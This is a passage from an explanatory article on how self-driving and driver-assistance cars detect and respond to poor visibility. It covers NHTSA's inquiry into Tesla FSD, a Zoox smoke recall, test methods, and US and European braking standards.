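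Another approach trains several networks from different random starting points and compares their answers. If four networks give a candidate scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.5. Four scores of 0.5 have the same average but a different meaning: the networks agree that the evidence is ambiguous. The entropy $H$, the measure of uncertainty that some methods try to reduce while the car drives, separates the two cases:

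$$\text{disagreement} = H(\text{average score}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each score})$$

This is 0.37 in the first case and zero in the second. Strong disagreement suggests an input unlike the training data, because training did not push the networks towards the same answer on such inputs. But four networks need about four times the computation of one, and they can all agree on a wrong answer, such as an empty road when thick fog hides a car from all of them.

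Software can also test directly whether an input is unfamiliar. It records the average and spread of the network's internal features on the training data, then measures how far each new image lies from that average relative to the spread. If one such measure follows a bell curve, about 0.27% of ordinary images lie more than three standard deviations out. At 12 images a second, flagging those images would cause about 117 false alarms an hour. Requiring 12 flagged images in a row would remove most of them but delay the warning by a second, in which a car at 97 km/h travels 27 m.

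A more basic problem is that this test detects unfamiliar data rather than lost signal. A carnival float may set off the alarm because it is unlike anything in the training data, even though it is clearly visible. Training on fog can also make the alarm less sensitive to fog that still hides a pedestrian.

### Comparing sensors, and comparing with the past

If the radar registers something moving in the lane and the camera detects nothing there, at least one of them is wrong. Software can treat repeated disagreement as a sign of degradation without knowing which sensor failed. The check fails when both sensors miss the same object, and radar clutter can trigger it when the camera is working well. A car with only cameras can compare those with overlapping views, but they share most weaknesses.

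Any car can check for failing perception by comparing what it detects now with what it detected moments ago. If the tracker has followed a vehicle 30 m ahead in the same lane for ten seconds, that vehicle cannot simply vanish. When the detections stop and nothing has come between the two vehicles, the loss is evidence that the sensors can no longer detect what is there. The car should then slow down rather than accelerate into the apparent gap. This check works only if the detector found the vehicle in the first place.

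Consistency checks can also perform very badly. In the FlyTrap tests on person-following trackers, VOGUES flagged harmless umbrellas more often than attacks redesigned to evade it. This is weak evidence of how such checks handle weather, which isn't designed to evade them, but it shows why a detection rate can't be judged without the false-alarm rate.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Dangerously poor visibility is rare, so even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose it occurs in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and a check detects 95% of those minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes, the check raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Drivers who get a false alarm about every 100 minutes may learn to ignore the alarms.

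A stricter threshold might lower the false alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 70%. Drivers would then get 70 correct alarms and 100 false ones, which would make the warning far more believable, but the check would miss 30 dangerous minutes instead of 5. These rates are illustrative. Judging a real system requires its actual counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, which the US regulator was still asking Tesla for in July 2026.

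### The inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving

On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened inquiry PE24031 into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-only Level 2 system. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four Teslas had crashed with FSD switched on after entering sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The agency estimated that 2.4 million vehicles had the system.

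At that stage, the suspected defect was a failure to react properly to poor visibility. By 18 March 2026, when NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, it had narrowed to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. The number of crashes had risen to nine, still with one death, and the estimated number of vehicles to 3.2 million. The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

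Tesla's cars already had a degradation detection system when the fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla developed the system when it began dropping radar in mid-2021, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla filed the required crash report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the system the next day. The dates suggest a connection, though the agency does not state one. In March 2026, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

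The agency's findings do not all cover the same crashes:

| Finding | Crashes it covers |
|---|---|
| The system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, and/or gave no alert until immediately before the crash | The crashes that the agency had reviewed |
| The system did not detect a degraded state, and/or did not alert the driver in time to react | Additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, number not given |
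| FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it | "Each of these crashes", which most naturally means the additional ones |
| Tesla's update, had the cars had it, "may have affected" the incident | Three of the nine, by Tesla's own analysis |

The additional crashes may be among the nine, since NHTSA lists two of those as coming from the manufacturer, but NHTSA does not confirm this. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* applies the finding about lost vehicles to the crashes in general, which is broader than NHTSA's wording.

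The repeated "and/or" groups together failures that need different fixes. If the software never detected the glare, it needs a better visibility estimate. If it detected the glare but gave no warning until the last second, the threshold or the alert rule is at fault. Losing track of a vehicle ahead also needs a different fix from never detecting it, because only a lost track could have served as a warning.

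Tesla's "three of the nine" could include crashes that the update would not have prevented, because "affected" could mean that the driver would have had an earlier alert and crashed anyway. The update might therefore have prevented three of these crashes or none. The remaining six do not give the update a miss rate of two-thirds, because the sample includes only crashes. It leaves out every case in which the system detected fog, warned the driver and the driver slowed down and avoided a crash. Tesla also described data and labelling problems that prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

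### What the regulator still lacked

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) contains 24 numbered requests to Tesla, which show how much the agency had yet to establish after 20 months.

It asked for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Without those distances, nobody can calculate a safe speed for each condition. It also asked Tesla how much time passes between fog or dust coming into view and the software recognising it, between recognition and the alert, and between the alert and the system switching itself off. These times would show how much of the delay occurs before the software recognises the poor visibility and how much occurs after. Tesla also had to describe any braking before the switch-off, and any poor visibility that the system cannot recognise.

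NHTSA also asked about two versions of the detection software, called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it wanted the threshold, the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It wanted the same counts for every change Tesla had made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, along with any trade-offs the company had observed. Such changes could also have removed some correct alarms.

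An update in 2024 changed Tesla's "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, a driver looking at the road could miss the message on the screen. Reducing interruptions would be a reason for the change if false alarms were common, but the letter does not include Tesla's reason. The agency asked Tesla for its reason and for any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

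In Request 4, NHTSA asked for the internal messages, test records and safety assessments behind "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had submitted earlier in the inquiry. NHTSA considers the document "particularly relevant" to changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The letter does not include details of the document's contents, so the title is not evidence of what Tesla's engineers had concluded about radar.

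The agency was also interested in what drivers believe. It asked Tesla to confirm or correct a list of public statements, including Elon Musk's claim, in reply to a post about trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla states in a footnote on its website that drivers must supervise actively. A driver who has read Musk's reply but not the footnote has less reason to expect that they will need to act in fog.

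Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash, alert design and reducing false alarms. Answers on detection distance and timing were still due in August. After the Fairfield crash of 13 October, Digital Trends still described the investigation as under way.

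Much of what Tesla supplies may stay private. In its March *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked the agency to withhold the marked parts of its data on eight reported incidents, arguing that they reveal what its software can do and how it investigates crashes. Electrek reports that the agency typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by about September 2027, and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

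### A robotaxi in smoke

On 20 June 2026 an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, drove into heavy smoke at a fire. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the event in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the smoke obscured the scene, and nobody had yet put out cones. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Nobody was hurt, and a remote worker guided the vehicle back out before the emergency crew closed two of the three lanes with cones.

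Zoox's vehicles carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so having only one kind of sensor was not the problem. Radar should have worked almost normally in the smoke, as it does in fog, so it would have given little sign that the smoke was there. A planner relying on radar may therefore keep the vehicle moving even when the cameras can no longer detect a hose or a firefighter on the road. It is unknown whether anything like this happened, because Zoox left the cause field blank and did not report what each sensor recorded.

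The hard braking shows that the software responded, but too late to stay out of the smoke. It may have been responding to the smoke itself or to a fire engine that appeared inside it. The software could already detect smoke to some extent, since Zoox describes the remedy as enhancing an "existing capability". Zoox reported on 8 July that it had added measures to keep its vehicles away from active fires, and it released new software to them on 15 July. The recall covered all 105 vehicles.

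Zoox reviewed its records and found no other event of this kind, but if the search relied on the software's own record of smoke, it would have missed any smoke the software failed to detect. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before the recall, the head of US road safety had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews.

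The software seems to have responded late in both the Tesla crashes and the Zoox event. FSD needs to warn the driver early enough for them to act, but the Zoox vehicle had nobody on board, so its software had to choose a safe action itself.

### Slow down, hand over, stop or refuse the trip

Slowing down is the response with the fewest side effects. If the software can reliably detect a stationary object at distance $D$, starts braking after a delay $t$ and decelerates at $a$, the highest speed at which it can stop in time is

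$$v_{\max} = a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2D}{a}} - t\right)$$

A car that detects obstacles at 30 m, starts braking after half a second and slows at 7 m/s² can stop in time from at most 62 km/h. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², the limit is 49 km/h. Ideally the car slows to a safe speed before its view deteriorates. Slowing gently, at 2 m/s², from 97 to 62 km/h takes about 107 m, so the software has to recognise a fog bank or a plume of smoke before the car enters it. A check that measures only the air around the car will detect it too late.

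Handing over to a human takes longer than braking automatically. The driver has to notice the alert, look at the road, work out what is wrong and then brake or steer. A driver who is already watching may need a second or two, and one who is reading a message needs more. The table gives the total stopping distance for several delays, with braking at 7 m/s².

| Delay before braking | At 50 km/h | At 97 km/h |
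|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds (software) | 21 m | 66 m |
| 2 seconds | 42 m | 106 m |
| 4 seconds | 69 m | 160 m |
| 8 seconds | 125 m | 268 m |

An alert one second before a crash at 97 km/h leaves 27 m, which is not enough in any row of the table. Uber's car in Tempe sounded its alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. Taking over may not help much in fog anyway, because fog reduces contrast for the driver as well as the camera. In low sun, a driver can pull down a visor. The car should therefore begin slowing as soon as it issues the alert, without waiting for the driver.

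Drivers also become less ready to take over as the system gets better. Researchers call this automation complacency, and Digital Trends explains that it grows when the car handles routine driving smoothly. After months of easy trips in clear weather, a driver may be least attentive on the first foggy morning. NHTSA has asked Tesla for data on how quickly drivers react when FSD needs them to take over, and for a list of what they may do with their hands until then.

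A driverless vehicle can stop safely in a parking bay, but stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two Teslas that stopped on American freeways in October 2025. Other vehicles hit both of them, and a driver died in each crash. Nobody has established why the cars stopped. A medical emergency or a sleeping driver would explain it as well as a false alarm would, so the crashes show only that stopping in fast traffic is dangerous. Fog increases the danger because the driver behind can't see the stopped car either. A vehicle that stops inside smoke may also block a fire engine. Pulling over before the fog or smoke is better, but a vehicle can do that only if it recognises the danger from a distance.

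A fleet operator can also refuse the trip or reroute the car, as Waymo did with its weather restrictions after the flood and Zoox did with active fires. A false alarm then means a late or cancelled ride, so the operator can set a much lower threshold for doing this than for braking on a motorway. Forecasts give hours of warning of fog, but a fire can start while the car is on its way, and a low sun can blind a camera as soon as the road turns west.

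## How is robustness tested, and what does each test show?

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat crosses an unlit road at night, in fog with 100 m visibility, while a car approaches at 60 km/h on low beams. If the car starts braking half a second after detecting her, it needs about 28 m to stop on a dry road (braking at 7 m/s²) and 43 m on a wet one (4 m/s²). Developers can test for this hazard with recorded data, in simulation, in a fog chamber or on a test track, on public roads with a supervising driver, and by monitoring cars after release. No single method both covers everything from the fog droplets to the brakes and repeats the test often enough to give a reliable failure rate.

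### Tests on recorded data

The cheapest test runs a detector on stored recordings and compares its boxes with human labels. Every version of the software receives the same input, so engineers who change the network can find out overnight which pedestrians it newly detects or misses. But the recording stays the same whatever the software decides. If a new version would have braked earlier, the recorded car still keeps its original speed, so the test measures detection and tracking but not whether the car would have stopped.

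Recordings of the conditions to be tested may not exist. Mahin and colleagues tested their detectors on 490 fog images containing 238 people and on 487 night images containing 829 people, but had no separate set for fog at night. Adding the losses in performance from fog and from darkness would not give the correct loss for fog at night. In daylight, fog with a visibility of 100 m leaves about 28% of the contrast at 43 m. If headlights are the only light, their light crosses the fog twice, so only about 8% of it returns. The headlights also light up the fog in front of the car.

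Even 238 people are too few for a detailed analysis. If a detector finds half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Dividing them equally into four distance bands would raise the margin to about 13 points for each band. The true uncertainty is larger because people in the same image share the same fog, so their results are not independent.

### How an average hides the dangerous error

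The table compares two versions of a detector on an invented test set of 1,000 pedestrians.

| Condition | Pedestrians | Found by old version | Found by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 900 | 882 | 891 |
| Clear night | 80 | 68 | 68 |
| Fog at night | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 954 (95.4%) | 959 (95.9%) |

The new version has the better average, but it misses everyone in fog at night. A developer who looks only at the average in the bottom row would release it without noticing this failure.

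Giving each condition equal weight helps, but the average can still hide a bad result. Mahin and colleagues use a "Weather Robustness Index", which divides a detector's average score over fog, rain, snow and night by its score in clear weather. A detector that kept 99% of its clear-weather score in fog, 80% in snow, 73% in rain and 44% at night would get 0.74, which they rate "moderately weak" despite the severe loss at night.

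Averages in crash statistics can also hide failures in particular conditions. Automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% on average but has no benefit on unlit roads at night, where more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen, according to an IIHS statement in Automotive World's *IIHS*.

Results should also be separated by object class and by distance. A missed bus and a missed child are different failures, and a wrong class matters less if the car still brakes. Distance matters because of the time left to act. At a speed $v$ and a distance $d$, the time to collision is $d/v$. With a delay $t$ and a deceleration $a$, the car can stop only if it detects the pedestrian while

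$$\frac{d}{v} \;\ge\; t + \frac{v}{2a}$$

At 60 km/h, the limit is 1.7 seconds on the dry road and 2.6 seconds on the wet one.

A score that counts every image equally does not reflect this limit. A camera taking 12 images a second records about 54 as the car travels from 80 m to 5 m away from the pedestrian. Suppose one detector finds her in every image from 38 m onwards, and so scores 44%. The car can stop in time on the dry road but not on the wet one. A second detector misses her only between 50 m and 25 m, just as she steps off the kerb. It scores 67%, but the car hits her even on the dry road. A tracker that bridged the gap would not help, because it would predict that she was still standing at the kerb.

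A better test counts each approach once and checks whether the tracker had a confirmed track, with roughly the right position and velocity, before the time limit. It should report results separately for each speed, because a detection at 35 m is too late at 60 km/h on the wet road but early enough at 50 km/h.

### Searching for failures in simulation

In a simulator, the car's braking changes what happens next, so engineers can test whether it stops for a pedestrian crossing the road. They can also repeat the crossing without endangering anyone. But there are too many combinations of conditions to test them all. Six settings (such as visibility, car speed, walking speed, coat brightness, road friction and the moment the pedestrian steps out) with ten values each make a million combinations. At 10 seconds per run, one computer working in real time would need about 116 days.

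Scenario search concentrates on the dangerous combinations. The engineers choose a measure of danger, such as the smallest gap $g$ between car and pedestrian during a run, and the search looks for the settings $\theta$ that make it smallest:

$$\min_{\theta}\; g(\theta)$$

The software might begin with 200 random runs and fit a rough model of how the gap depends on the settings. It then picks settings for the next run where the model predicts a small gap, or where the prediction is very uncertain, and updates the model with the result. After a few hundred more runs, it may find that collisions cluster where visibility is below 120 m and she steps out when the car is 40 to 50 m away. Engineers can then examine what the detector and tracker did in those runs.

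The number of collisions found this way isn't a failure rate, because the search deliberately looks for them. To estimate a rate, engineers have to weight each run by how common its settings are on real roads. If $p(\theta)$ is how often the settings occur in reality and $q(\theta)$ is how often they occur in the test, the estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\hat{P}(\text{collision}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i)}$$

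where $c_i$ is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If 50 out of 1,000 runs end in a collision, but the test chose those settings 100 times as often as they occur in reality, the estimated rate is 0.05% rather than 5%. The formula assumes that the engineers know $p$, which is doubtful for rare weather, and that $q$ covers every setting that can lead to a collision. The search also can't find a failure caused by something it never varies. A simulator without reflective clothing would not reveal the problem that the IIHS found with reflective strips.

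The harder question is whether the simulated sensors fail in the same way as real ones. Li and colleagues measured one such gap in 2026: a detector scored less than half as well in real heavy snow as in real light snow, but equally well in the simulated versions of the two. A search using that simulated snow would wrongly conclude that heavier snow is no more dangerous. A single correction factor would not fix this either, since the simulation was far too harsh for light snow and roughly right for heavy snow. (The real recordings came from different scenes, which may account for some of the difference.)

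A direct check of the simulator for the foggy crossing would place a mannequin at measured distances in real fog, record it, and then rebuild the same scene in the simulator. Comparing the distances at which the detector first finds the mannequin would be more useful than judging how realistic the simulated picture looks. If the detector finds it at 50 m in the simulator but at 35 m in reality, the simulated car has an extra 0.9 seconds at 60 km/h. The wet road requires detection at 43 m, so the car would stop in time in the simulator but collide in reality. Agreement at one fog density would not prove that the simulator is accurate at another.

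### Fog chambers and test tracks

In a fog chamber, engineers can test real sensors in real droplets and repeat a test at roughly the same visibility. The chamber is well suited to measuring the distance at which a detector first finds the pedestrian. But a 30 m chamber is too short to test whether a car detects her at 43 m, or to let a car approach at 60 km/h and brake. The droplets in artificial fog may also differ in size from those in natural fog.

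A test track adds the moving car and its brakes. The result includes every delay from camera exposure to brake pressure, which makes it the best direct evidence that a car can stop in the tested conditions. But each run takes time to set up, so testers use few mannequins and simple movements. Carmakers also know the published tests in advance and can tune their software to them. A good result may not apply to a pedestrian who carries a box, pauses halfway or wears a different coat. Most tracks can't produce natural fog on demand, and official automatic braking tests exclude it.

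### The US automatic-braking rule

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) is the US rule for automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, under *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. The table lists the standard's pedestrian tests.

| Pedestrian | Car's speed | Walking speed | Lighting |
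|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right, to the middle of the car's path | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | Day; dark with low beams; dark with high beams |
| Adult crossing from the right, to a quarter of the car's width | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | Day |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 km/h | 8 km/h | Day |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | 5 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the road, facing away | 10–55 km/h | 0 | Day; dark with low beams; dark with high beams |
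| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 10–65 km/h | 5 km/h | Day; dark with low beams; dark with high beams |

Daylight means at least 2,000 lux on the road, and darkness means at most 0.2 lux, not counting the car's own lights. The car must warn the driver and then brake by itself without touching the mannequin. A car that slows from 60 to 5 km/h but still touches the mannequin fails. The tester can choose any speed within the range, so a carmaker can't prepare for just one speed.

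These conditions are demanding at night. A car needs about 14 m to stop from the 25 mph (40 km/h) used in the IIHS tests, and 28 m from the top speed in the federal crossing test. At twice the distance, the pedestrian is smaller and darker in the image, so the Subaru's excellent results at the lower speed don't show that it would pass the federal test. Driving Vision News' *AEB* (2026) describes pedestrian detection by low beams alone as "still a pain in the neck".

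The rule excludes tests in rain, snow, fog or smoke and requires a dry road. It also excludes driving towards or away from the sun when the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 25 degrees of the car's direction. The tests in the dark don't include children, although detectors have more trouble with children than with adults. The tests in which the car approaches another vehicle take place only in daylight.

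The rule requires the system to detect malfunctions continuously, including reduced performance "caused solely by sensor obstructions", and to show the driver a warning light. Mud on the camera's window clearly counts, but fog may not, since it hides the road without blocking the sensor. The system must also warn the driver if it changes its own performance to a level that will no longer meet the braking requirements.

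Only two tests check for unnecessary braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate at 80 km/h, and in the other it passes between two parked vehicles at the same speed. The automatic system must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's braking. Both take place in daylight, so a carmaker could pass the night tests by lowering its detection threshold in the dark, even if the car then braked for reflections. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers have complained about braking triggered by overpass shadows and by guardrails on curves. Neither car test reproduces those conditions.

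### Amendments and delays to the rule

NHTSA issued its automatic emergency braking standard in May 2024, and most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029. In November 2024 the agency clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in the hidden-pedestrian test (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Two months later it delayed that amendment's effective date (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2025).

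On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to 1 September 2031. According to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, small manufacturers would have until September 2032, and the proposal also covers permitted variations in test speed and a procedure for checking that the system detects its own malfunctions. The 2029 deadline stands for now because the extension is only a proposal, although FenderBender's headline and Land Line's report both treat it as settled.

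CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency's main evidence for the delay is preliminary testing, in which 2025 models had difficulty at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA is concerned that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles, which would then be illegal to sell. Safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary.

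Carmakers want changes to the requirements as well as more time. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025, and National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court then put the case on hold while the government reviewed the rule. According to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, the group considers the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology, objects in particular to the requirement to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), and warns that cars would brake erratically.

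Poor results in low light are also a reason to have the rule, because many pedestrians die in those conditions, though false braking is a real problem. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. If the agency publishes results for each model, speed and beam setting, outsiders could judge whether two more years are necessary.

Consumer ratings could pressure manufacturers before the deadline. NHTSA had planned to include automatic braking for pedestrians in its ratings for 2026 models, but postponed this to 2027 models after carmakers complained that test procedures for pedestrian protection in crashes were missing (Insurance Journal, 2025).

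### Night tests in Euro NCAP

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) rates cars for buyers by awarding points, so a car can do badly in a night test and still be sold. Driving Vision News describes Euro NCAP tests with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists at up to 60 km/h, where daytime tests account for two-thirds of the points. Most of the night tests use street lights and low beams. The only night test without street lights uses high beams and runs at up to 60 km/h for automatic braking and up to 80 km/h for collision warnings and emergency steering support.

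That list doesn't include low beams on an unlit road, the hardest lighting in the US rule. High beams reach about 150 m, so a car at 60 km/h lights the pedestrian for 9 seconds before reaching her. Low beams point downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers, so they light her later. A high European score therefore doesn't predict a pass in the US test.

Driving Vision News published this description before Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols took effect, so the speeds, lighting and share of points may have changed. Earlier Euro NCAP protocols required dry weather and visibility of more than 1 km. At that visibility, an object 43 m away keeps at least 88% of its daytime contrast, so a rating earned under those protocols is almost no evidence of how a car performs in thick fog.

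### What a run of successes proves

Suppose engineers test the foggy crossing $n$ times and the car stops every time. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad \Rightarrow \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

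If a vehicle avoids the pedestrian in all 300 test runs, engineers can claim only that its failure rate in that situation is below 1%. A fleet that met 10,000 such pedestrians a year could hit up to 100 of them. Showing a rate below 0.01% would take 30,000 runs without a failure. One failure in 300 runs would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

The federal standard does not specify how many times a test must be repeated. A single failure definitely shows a weakness, but a single successful run rules out only failure rates above 95%. A successful run is useful mainly because, on engineering grounds, a car that stops at 60 km/h will probably also stop at 50, and because the tester can choose the speed.

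Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the engineers made the 300 runs over ten nights, 30 per night, and each night's fog defeated the detector either every time or never. They then have ten independent results instead of 300, and the limit is about 26%. Varying the fog, coat, road and walking direction tells the engineers more than repeating one crossing. After a software change, successes with the old version count as evidence for the new one only if the change could not have affected the result.

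### Supervised driving on public roads

Testing a supervised car on public roads can expose it to hazards that nobody thought to include in a simulator or set up on a track, such as a pedestrian with an umbrella or a reflective road sign that looks like headlights in the fog. But if the supervising driver takes over, engineers can't observe whether the car would have stopped, and a cautious driver may take over when the car was about to brake correctly. Engineers can replay the takeover in simulation to estimate the outcome, but the estimate depends on how accurate the simulated sensors are.

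Fog at night is also rare. If it makes up 0.1% of a fleet's driving, then 200 million miles, close to the total that Waymo gives for its driverless cars, would include only 200,000 miles in those conditions. If the fleet hit no pedestrians in those miles, we could say with 95% confidence only that the collision rate in fog at night is below one per 67,000 miles. To show that it is below one per 10 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 30 million miles in fog at night without hitting a pedestrian, which would take 30 billion miles of driving overall.

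Counting miles is also a poor substitute for counting encounters. If a pedestrian crosses in front of a car once in every 1,000 of those miles, the fleet has met only 200 such pedestrians, and its failure rate per encounter could still be 1.5%. A company that keeps its cars parked when fog is thick may have no encounters in those conditions. Its safety record supports the decision to stay parked but doesn't show how its cars would perform in fog.

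### What safety standards ask a developer to show

Since no realistic number of failure-free test runs is enough to show that a system is safe, safety standards require an argument that combines several kinds of evidence. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a working camera that can't resolve a pedestrian in fog. The developer has to identify the conditions that can trigger such a failure, test known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the fog example, this could mean showing that the car detects the pedestrian in time below a certain speed, that it detects thicker fog and slows down, and that testing found no common situation in which it fails to do either.

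ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, applies this kind of argument to machine learning. It covers the requirements for a learned component, the data used to train and test it, and monitoring in use. A developer should be able to show that the data include people in dark clothing at the necessary distances in fog at night or, if the data lack such cases, explain what protects the pedestrian. Neither document sets a minimum detection rate, so both can apply to very different vehicles, but compliance depends on how strictly an assessor judges the developer's argument.

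In countries that apply UN rules, a government authority must also approve the system. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians. It requires the system to have a strategy for when conditions shorten its sensors' range, such as not switching on, handing control back to the driver or slowing down. The UN's broader method for assessing automated driving combines simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit of the developer's safety management and reporting after release. An auditor can therefore check whether the simulator's detection distance in fog matches the track results.

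Testing alone can't practically show that a system meets aviation's strictest safety targets. Designers of large aircraft conventionally aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that rate directly would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning therefore calls for developers to define the operating conditions, show that the data represent them, and control how the network learns, as well as test the result. At sea, the international collision regulations require a look-out by sight and hearing. These rules were written for human crews, so a developer who wants a camera and a detector to do this job also has to show that they are an adequate substitute in fog, rain and darkness.

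In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA had proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, but withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*. Information collected after vehicles are released is therefore more important.

### Crash reports after release

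NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes involving driverless systems or Level 2 driver assistance. A Level 2 crash is reportable only if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Because the reports come from ordinary roads and drivers, they can reveal failures that no test included. The inquiry into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility began with four of these reports. NHTSA later counted nine crashes, and it lists report numbers under the order for seven of them.

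Crash rates can't be calculated from these reports, because companies do not have to supply their mileage or the number of vehicles in use. Suppose a company reports 10 crashes in fog and 990 in clear weather. Its cars crash about twice as often per mile in fog if fog accounts for 0.5% of its miles, but about a fifth as often if it accounts for 5%. Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, counts nearly 4,000 Tesla reports, about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, but acknowledges that Tesla's systems probably also cover the most miles.

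Redactions in crash reports remove much of what an outsider would need to find a perception failure. Lambert reports that Tesla withholds the written account of the crash in 99.9% of its reports, along with the software version and whether the car was inside its approved operating area. Tesla does disclose the place, month, time, vehicle, road type and a pre-crash speed. A journalist can use these to match a report to local news, but can't tell from them whether the car detected a pedestrian. Tesla says the withheld details are confidential business information. They could help a competitor, but GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of their accounts, which weakens the case for withholding nearly all of them.

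Some crash reports arrive too late to give much warning. Tesla took 212 days to report the fatal crash of November 2023. The deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, so the gap alone doesn't prove that Tesla broke the rule. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla reports that had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed the delays on a data collection fault that it said it had fixed. Tesla also described data and labelling problems to NHTSA, so there may be more cases than the nine known.

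Tesla's public safety figures use different rules from the federal order. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Markey and Blumenthal object that Tesla counts a crash only if Full Self-Driving was on at impact or in the 5 seconds before it (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). If a driver took over in fog 8 seconds before a crash, the crash would be in the federal data but not in Tesla's figures. The senators also object that Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with a federal category of crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are milder. That comparison would make Tesla's cars look safer even if they crashed as often as others.

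Automatically collected data can also miss severe crashes. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that a poor mobile connection or damage to the car's communication equipment may keep it from recording some events. This is plausible, but it means the missing crashes aren't a random sample, because the worst impacts are the most likely to destroy the equipment.

NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning tool, not a way to compare companies. That description fits its design, and the visibility inquiry shows that the order can provide early warning. But a system based only on crashes misses cases where a car fails to detect a pedestrian in fog and the pedestrian jumps clear. The senators want companies to report mileage, road type, operating conditions and some incidents that don't involve a crash.

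Measuring how many miles a car drives in each type of weather would require a source other than the car's own visibility check. A car that fails to detect fog would record foggy miles as clear, so its failures in fog would count as failures in clear weather. Matching each trip's time and place to weather-station records would avoid part of this error, although a station several kilometres away can miss a small fog bank.
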